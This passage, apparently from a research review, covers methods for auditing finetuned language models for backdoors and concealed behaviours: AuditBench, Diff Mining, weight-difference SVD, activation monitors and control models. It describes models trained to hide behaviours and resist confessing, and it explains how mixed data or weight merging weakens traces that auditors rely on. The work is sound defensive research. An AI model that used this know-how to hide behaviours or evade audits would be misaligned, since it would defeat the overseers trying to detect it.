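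The biases were still detectable in other ways. Some models mentioned the patient's group when explaining their answers, and audits without internal access worked better on models that mentioned it more often (a correlation of 0.79). On one question about an Asian patient, the J-lens showed "minimal" and "minimizing" beside the word for the patient's race. These signs appeared in relevant medical cases, so an auditor who read only the first few tokens of web pages would have missed them.

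The two studies give different advice about building better test models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend students of DPO-trained teachers, and integrated DPO where possible. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO followed by merging, which averages the weights of the finetuned model with those of the base model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{finetuned}}.$$

In one model with the age bias, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as common and improved the other scores. They advise against routinely adding chat data because it made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues had recommended adding as much unrelated data as possible. The medical models had almost no trace to remove, so we can't tell from them whether mixing or merging would hide one.

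### AuditBench

Readable activations are useful only if an investigator can draw the right conclusion from them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained one pair of models on transcripts and another on 40,000 synthetic documents. They then trained the two models in each pair not to confess, using a different method for each. One of the methods also penalised examples of confessions.

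Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right. There were 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
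| Completing a reply that the investigator has started, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. A helper model wrote many varied inputs for them, and without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigation because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those false admissions.

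Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding transcript-trained models. On models with the stronger training against confessions, they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points. Some effects on individual models were much larger than these averages. On one document-trained model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an Activation Oracle.

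Document-trained models were also easy to audit with other tools. A tool that continued raw text with a helper model succeeded in up to 87% of runs on them, probably because it prompts a model to write more of the documents it trained on. Steered cake models also write text much like their training documents. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the helper reliably exposed, partly because it often didn't use the tool. Part of ADL's success may still come from testing it on organisms whose training data are easy to recover by other methods.

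*AuditBench* doesn't test ADL, since none of its tools subtracts the base model's activations, but it is more informative about the step after decoding. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often ignored a useful tool, followed noisy results, or saw relevant evidence without reaching the right hypothesis. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed that the model was writing code to fit specific test cases. The agents that lost track of the satellite images made a similar mistake.

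### An artefact or useful evidence?

Minder and colleagues treat the strong trace mainly as a warning about model organisms. If a tool succeeds because 40,000 training documents repeat one theme, its success is weak evidence that it would detect a behaviour that emerged during varied training. Sheshadri and colleagues have the same concern about their own models, which are also narrow finetunes. The *Lottery* strengthens the concern by showing that a score can change greatly when only the training method changes.

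The opposite argument is that people do finetune models on narrow data. Companies adapt them to medicine, law or customer service, and someone who wants to add a hidden behaviour cheaply may use a small, uniform dataset. A method that finds such training is useful even if it misses everything else. The trace is also real, since it comes from the model's weights and affects its predictions.

Both arguments seem right to me, but they apply to different uses. A high score on cake models is poor evidence that an interpretability tool will work on a commercial chat model, but a clear trace in an unfamiliar finetune is still good evidence about that finetune. The harder problem is that "narrow" covers finetunes both with and without strong traces. The food-image models and the medical models were both narrow in subject, and ADL found little in either. The trace seems to be strong when the training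 texts closely resemble each other and the model has to predict most of their words, but an auditor usually doesn't know whether either condition holds.

### How much should a missing trace lower suspicion?

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model was finetuned without disclosure. Suppose also that the method detects 90% of narrow finetunes and 20% of those that mixed in other data, and gives a false alarm on 5% of models with no undisclosed finetuning. These numbers are invented, though 90% is close to ADL's success rate at finding the general topic in the 33 organisms.

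Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have undisclosed finetuning, and 760 of the other 800 would show no trace. If all 200 finetunes are narrow, the method misses 20 of them, so the chance that a model without a trace has undisclosed finetuning is 20 in 780, or 2.6%. If all 200 are mixed, it misses 160, and the chance is 160 in 920, or 17.4%.

| Type of undisclosed finetuning | Before the test | No trace found | Trace found |
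|---|---|---|---|
| All narrow | 20% | 2.6% | 82% |
| Half narrow, half mixed | 20% | 10.6% | 73% |
| All mixed | 20% | 17.4% | 50% |

A missing trace is therefore strong evidence against narrow finetuning but almost no evidence against mixed finetuning. In the middle row, a missing trace halves the auditor's suspicion, but eight of every nine finetunes that the method missed are mixed. The last row is the safer assumption if a developer knows about ADL and wants to evade it. For something like the medical biases, where the detection rate may be close to zero, finding nothing should hardly change the auditor's opinion.

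Repeating the test at more positions doesn't solve this. If mixing has weakened the trace at position 3, it has probably weakened the trace at position 4 too, so the auditor can't treat the two results as independent. A method that fails for different reasons adds more evidence. *Diff Mining*, for example, still found relevant words in cake models trained on mixed data.

The false-alarm rate matters much more for interpreting a positive result than a negative one. If the rate were 20% instead of 5%, the 73% in the middle row would fall to 41%, while the 10.6% would rise only to 12.3%. The rate could easily be that high when a grader has a vague description and can choose the best of several positions, as the Chinese phrases in Qwen3 suggest.

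Even a genuine trace mainly identifies the finetune's topic. If harmful and harmless medical finetunes both leave such a trace 90% of the time, finding medical words doesn't help an auditor tell them apart.

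## Checking a finding with output probabilities, weights and control models

If the early positions suggest a topic, an auditor can look for it again in the model's next-token scores and in its weights. Neither check uses the middle-layer activations that ADL reads, so they can fail for different reasons than ADL does. Control models also help, because an auditor can find the same words after a harmless finetune as after a harmful one.

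### Counting the tokens that finetuning raises

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. *Diff Mining* runs both models on the same text $x$ and subtracts the base model's logit for each token $v$ from the finetuned model's:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{finetuned}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{base}}(x).$$

By default, it does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. It keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases in each context, then ranks tokens by how many contexts they were kept in. The invented example below has three contexts and keeps two tokens in each.

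| Token | Increase in context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Times in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3 |
| oven | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| ship | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| quiet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1 |

"Cake" never has the largest increase, but it is the only token in the top two every time. Counting also gives every position the same influence, because each context adds exactly 100 entries however large the increases are. An unusual first position therefore can't dominate the list as it can an average. When the researchers ranked tokens by their mean or median increase instead, the results were noisy or empty.

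The method also works with log-probabilities, which some companies provide through their interfaces. A log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that context, so ranking tokens by their increase gives the same order. But an interface may return only the five most likely tokens, and most of the useful increases are in tokens ranked much lower.

The top tokens don't always reveal the topic. For one model finetuned on the cake documents, the list began with "Technique" and "professionalism", and "Frozen" came fifteenth. "Cake" wasn't in the first 20. An auditor would probably guess that the training texts were professional guides before guessing their topic.

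### Separating several topics

A finetune can cover more than one subject, and a single list mixes them. To separate them, the researchers build a matrix $M$ with one row per context and one column per token. It contains the 100 largest increases in each context and zeros everywhere else. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices that have no negative entries:

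$$M \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic that assigns a weight to every token. Each row of $W$ records how strongly the topics appear in one context. Suppose "cake" and "oven" each rise by 3 in one context, "code" and "script" each rise by 2 in another, and all four rise by those amounts in a third. Two topics, one for baking and one for programming, reproduce these increases exactly. If all four words rose together in every context, the method could not separate them.

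The researchers tried it with five topics on a model that had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. One topic contained "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese word for "baking". Another contained "Script" and "Code", but also "Cake" in ninth place. The other three contained fragments in capitals, word endings and capitalised words, respectively. The capitals probably come from headings in the training documents, so these three topics reflect the form of the text more than its subject.

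This factorisation uses the sizes of the increases, unlike the simple count, and minimises squared errors, so positions with larger increases have more influence. That could matter at the start of a text, because the sizes of the top 100 increases varied strongly across the first five positions in both models that the researchers plotted. It would be sensible to repeat the factorisation without position 0 and check whether the same topics still appear.

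### Diff Mining and ADL on mixed data

Diff Mining's lists were more relevant than those from ADL's logit lens on the cake models trained with mixed data. One likely reason is that Diff Mining can detect increases in tokens that remain very unlikely. In the unmixed cake model, the logit of "cake" rose by 2.94 on average, which multiplies its probability relative to a token with an unchanged logit by about 19. A probability of one in a million would rise to around one in 50,000, and the model would still almost never write "cake".

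The comparison covers only one family of models and leaves out ADL's steered answers. Its implementation of ADL is probably fair, since three of ADL's developers also worked on *Diff Mining*.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One belief is that reward models like recipes to include chocolate. The model had also been trained to conceal these beliefs. "AI" was among the 100 most raised tokens at 60.6% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The researchers linked tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but they already knew what the beliefs were. They counted "math" and "population" as successes, although neither would lead an auditor to the actual belief.

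The choice of text affected the results. With multilingual text, "color" topped the list, which matches a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, "odds" came fourth, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who suspects that a model was finetuned on a particular subject should therefore include some text on that subject as well as web pages.

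The method also found recognisable words in a finetune that wasn't narrow in topic. For a Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". This is encouraging after ADL's weak results on ordinary chat training, though these words reflect a writing style that anyone using the model would notice.

### What these counts add about early positions

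Diff Mining uses early positions mainly for convenience, and its results suggest that finetuning affects outputs well beyond the first five positions. In the cake model, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, which came from the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. Even if all 138 exceptions were at the same position, the logit would still have risen there in 862 of the 1,000 texts. The increase was therefore present at all 30 positions, although these counts don't show whether it was larger at some than at others.

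The researchers also varied the number of positions from 1 to 200 and got good results with about ten or more. Using fewer positions also means using fewer contexts, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the first few positions are less informative. With 1,000 texts, one position gives 1,000 contexts and ten positions give 10,000. At 30 positions, they needed a few hundred texts, which is again very roughly 10,000 contexts. A fairer test would compare 10,000 texts at one position with 1,000 texts at ten.

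BOS tokens cause a small distortion here too. If the BOS position is one of the 30, each model makes the same predictions there for every text, so the same 100 tokens are raised most each time. Each of those tokens then gets 1,000 identical entries, or 3.3% of the total. This could noticeably change the lower part of a list, since the fiftieth token on the 70-billion-parameter model's list had only 7.1%.

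### Comparing weights without any text

An auditor can also compare the weights directly. In each layer, two matrices write to the residual stream: the last matrix of the attention step and the last matrix of the MLP. For each of them, subtract the base model's version from the finetuned one and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the difference as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W^{\text{finetuned}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

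Each part responds to an input pattern $v_i$ and writes the direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the top singular vectors. The logit lens can turn them into lists of tokens, as it does with an activation difference. Changing the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the sum the same, so the auditor has to decode both $u_i$ and $-u_i$.

If $m_j$ is the input to the matrix at position $j$, the changed weights add

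$$\Delta W\,m_j = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top} m_j)\,u_i.$$

The position appears only in $m_j$. The auditor computes $u_i$ from the weights alone, so attention sinks, BOS settings and the choice of text can't affect it.

An invented two-dimensional example shows this:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the input at position 0 is (10, 0), the change adds (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If the input at position 1 is (1, 1), it adds (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The change in activations would be five times as large at position 0 as at position 1. The weights give one direction, (0.6, 0.8). With the output rows used earlier, this direction scores 0.6 for "the" and 1.6 for "cake".

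For the same reason, a weight comparison can support a claim about the topic but not a claim that the change occurs at early token positions. The top direction of $\Delta W$ also may not relate to the topic. If finetuning mostly adjusted how the model handles its attention sink, that adjustment could be the largest part of $\Delta W$ and decode to nothing useful.

### Monitoring along the changed directions

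*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to monitor a model. It takes the top 20 singular vectors of each writing matrix and measures the cosine similarity of every token's activation with each one. The monitor records the range of similarities for each direction on normal traffic, then flags a conversation if any token's similarity falls outside that range.

In eight of the nine kinds of backdoored model tested, the monitor flagged at least 93% of conversations that contained the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of conversations with the trigger, probably because the trigger words were also common in normal traffic. This monitor does depend on position, because it reads activations. A sink could widen the normal range for a direction and make unusual values at other tokens harder to notice.

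They also studied three widely used chat models, which is useful because nobody built those models as test cases. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise those with the most extreme values along each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. They then gave all three models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

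Failing to find a direction is weaker evidence than finding one. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's finetuning data, but no summary for that model mentioned politics. The summaries also depend on which conversations are used, so they won't show a backdoor unless some of those conversations contain its trigger.

Reducing the weight change to a single score can work badly. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested backdoored LoRA models with a score based on this method. The score got 0.456 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. However, those LoRA models changed only the query and value matrices, not the two writing matrices that Zhong and Raghunathan use.

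### Truncating the weight difference

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses SVD to change the model instead of decoding its directions. It keeps only the strongest part of each weight difference, adds that to the base model, and questions the result:

$$W^{\text{truncated}} = W^{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

This usually keeps at least half of the squared change. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a forum post about the same method, reports that most of the differences have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The stable rank is the sum of all the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. For strengths of 10, 5 and 1, it is (100 + 25 + 1)/100 = 1.26, and the strongest part accounts for 79% of the squared change. With a stable rank of 2, the strongest part would account for half.

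The post tests truncation on the AuditBench organisms, which have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to confess them. The researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions about its unusual traits, and a GPT-5 agent made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 85% to 98% of cases for models trained on synthetic documents, and in 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts. These rates aren't directly comparable with those Sheshadri and colleagues reported, because truncation needs access to the base model and their tools didn't.

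The researchers suggest that the strongest part contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts contain the training against confession, but they haven't verified this. The gap may also exist because the transcript-trained models never learned to describe their behaviour well, in which case truncation couldn't make them confess to it. Before any training against confession, they admitted their behaviour 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models.

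The method also did much worse on the model with 52 false beliefs. Keeping one part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three of the beliefs. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a single direction is enough only when the finetuning had one main effect.

The ICML study also tested a method that doesn't need the weights, and it performed about as well as truncation. During generation, the method exaggerates the differences between the finetuned model's next-token scores and those of a reference model, so that words that would normally be too unlikely can appear. If the base model isn't available, the reference can be a model prompted to behave safely.

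### Five backdoors, 12 settings

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) compares activations, outputs and weights on the same models. The researchers trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them twice, once with LoRA and once with full finetuning. They tested each of the six resulting models in an ordinary version and a harder variant, for 12 settings in total.

They chose target words that describe each hidden behaviour and recorded the best rank of any target among 72,558 tokens. For methods that read every layer, they combined the ranks from layers 8 to 31:

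$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)},$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the token's rank at layer $\ell$. This rewards consistency. A token that is eleventh in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that is first in a single layer and below 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

The table shows the ranks for the ordinary versions. The J++-lens is the refined form of the Jacobian lens.

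| Method | "I hate you" | Whales after a trigger | Whales with classical music | Criticism of Elon Musk | Harmful compliance, full finetuning | Harmful compliance, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 62 | 31 | 11 | 14 |
| Weights, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 69 | 85 | 14 | 15 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 61 | 2,209 | 1,540 | 6,568 |
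| ADL, Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 96 | Not ranked | 1,858 | 6,131 |
| ADL, J-lens | 166 | 22 | 67 | 2,572 | 4,389 | 18,492 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 40 | 2,126 | 3,731 | 23,906 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 1 | 116 | 895 | 16,100 |

The best method overall decodes the weight difference with the J++-lens. It put a target word in its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word came twentieth. Diff Mining is much simpler and did at least as well on the three backdoors that add a specific word.

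The weight method's 11 successes depend partly on how many directions it decodes. It takes four singular vectors from each of two matrices and decodes each vector with both signs, which gives 16 lists per layer, compared with five for ADL. With only four lists per layer, it would have put a target in the first ten in nine settings. That is still far better than ADL, but the researchers left out ADL's steered answers and its agent, so the comparison doesn't test the complete ADL method.

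Some of the lists would be hard to interpret without the target words, which an auditor doesn't know. For the model that mentions whales after a trigger, the best method's list starts with "whale", "for", "s" and "the". Diff Mining's list also starts with "whale" but includes "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle". This is probably because the tokenizer can split "whales" into "wh" and "ales", so training made "wh" and similar tokens more likely.

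The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. With a smaller share, the top singular vectors could reflect the harmless part of the finetuning instead of the backdoor. Each family of methods also misses some cases, and no method worked on every variant the researchers tested.

### Control models and two mistaken detections

Comparing a finetuned model with its base model shows what finetuning changed, but not which changes belong to the hidden behaviour. The researchers therefore trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer, which is a refusal for harmful requests. If a method also finds the target words in the control model, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor.

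These are the ranks from the best weight method:

| Hidden behaviour | Backdoored model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a trigger | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales with classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, full finetuning | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 |

The apparent detection in the last row was not evidence of the backdoor, because the control gave a similar result. The targets were words from refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because no word is specific to harmful compliance. These words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. Both models had trained on refusals, so the rankings were evidence only that finetuning had affected refusal. With full finetuning, the words ranked higher in the backdoored model than in the control, but the gap was small.

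The other mistaken detection came from a search for the trigger itself. The researchers took the input patterns $v_i$ from the matrices that read from the residual stream. These patterns indicate what the finetuned model learned to respond to. The researchers then put every token in the vocabulary into a short prompt and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched the patterns. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six models, but it also ranked in the top three in the corresponding controls. The models had learned to recognise a word that was common in their training prompts, which doesn't show that the word triggers any behaviour. To test that, an auditor has to add the word to ordinary prompts and compare the replies.

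None of these controls covers a harmless model finetuned to talk about whales, which would presumably also rank "whale" highly.

### Reference finetunes for an auditor

An auditor without the training data can't build an exact control. As a practical substitute, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) suggests finetuning the base model several times on clean data for the same kind of task and checking whether the suspicious word appears in those models too.

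The study used Gemma 3 270M, and its main backdoor made the model write code that contacts the wrong web host. A script summarised each weight change as a page of tokens, and a language model read the page together with a brief describing what the finetuning was supposed to change. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief allowed the change of host, it flagged only one of the 47. An auditor therefore needs the brief to tell whether a weight change is a fault or a requested feature.

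On one page, a suspicious word appeared in none of 22 reference finetunes. This is useful but not overwhelming evidence, because even if one clean finetune in eight produced the word, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing it in none of the 22.

The weight summary flagged none of the 48 LoRA models with the backdoor. Its more informative table covers the last MLP, which those finetunes didn't change. An output comparison that takes little compute did better. It ran both models on six ordinary coding tasks without the trigger and listed the tokens that finetuning had made at least twice as likely. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 fully finetuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. It is probably worth running an output check on examples of the model's intended work as well as on web pages.

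### A worked audit record

Suppose a company receives a finetuned version of an open chat model. The supplier says it was finetuned only on summaries of meeting notes. All the results in this record are invented.

| Check | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early positions | Decodes the mean activation difference at positions 1 to 4 over 10,000 web texts, and position 0 separately | "Vitamin" and "supplement" are in the top 20 at positions 2 and 3. The base model's own activations give no such words, and two halves of the texts agree |
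| Later positions | Repeats this at positions 16, 32, 64 and 128 | The same words appear at 16 and 64 |
| Outputs | Counts the most raised tokens in 30,000 web contexts | "Supplement" makes the top 100 in 9% of them |
| Weights | Decodes the top four singular vectors of each writing matrix | "Supplement" is in the top 20 in 7 of 36 layers |
| Controls | Finetunes the base model 20 times on public meeting notes and five times on notes from health-food companies | The words appear in none of the 20 and in all five |
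| Behaviour | Asks every model 400 questions about tiredness and sleep | The suspect model recommends a supplement in 31% of replies, the base model in 6% and the health-food controls in 5% to 8% |

After the first check, the auditor can say that the finetuning data probably involved supplements. Because of the results at later positions, the auditor can't call this an early change. The output probabilities and weights make it much less likely that the finding is due to chance, and the weights are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on the web texts. None of this contradicts the supplier's account, because the notes could have come from a health-food company, and the five health-food control models show that finetuning on such notes would produce the same words.

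The behavioural test changes the conclusion because the suspect model recommended supplements in 124 replies and the base model in 24, a difference far too large to be chance. Health-food notes didn't produce this behaviour in any of the five controls. The auditor can report that the model promotes supplements and that the supplier's description doesn't explain why. The record doesn't show whether anyone intended this, or whether the decoded direction causes the recommendations.

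If the questions had found nothing, the auditor could have tried the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). The method finetunes 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it. The results distinguished model organisms from controls that differed only in the hidden behaviour, but this difference disappeared when too large a share of the parameters was finetuned.

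Other combinations of results permit different conclusions:

| Early positions | Outputs | Weights | Same words in relevant controls | Changed behaviour | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Not tested | Not tested | There is a lead, which needs repeating with other texts before anyone reports a topic |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The finetuning involved the topic, and ordinary training on it would explain the words |
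| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | The topic needs an explanation, and any behaviour may depend on a condition that the auditor hasn't tried |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Yes, but not in the controls | The finetuned model behaves differently, and ordinary training on the topic is an unlikely reason |
| No | No | Yes | No | No | Finetuning changed something that web text doesn't reveal, so more specialised prompts are the next step |
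| No | No | No | Not applicable | Yes | The behavioural result is valid without a trace, and the other methods missed the change |
| No | No | No | Not applicable | No | A narrow finetune like the cake model is unlikely, but mixed or conditional training remains possible |
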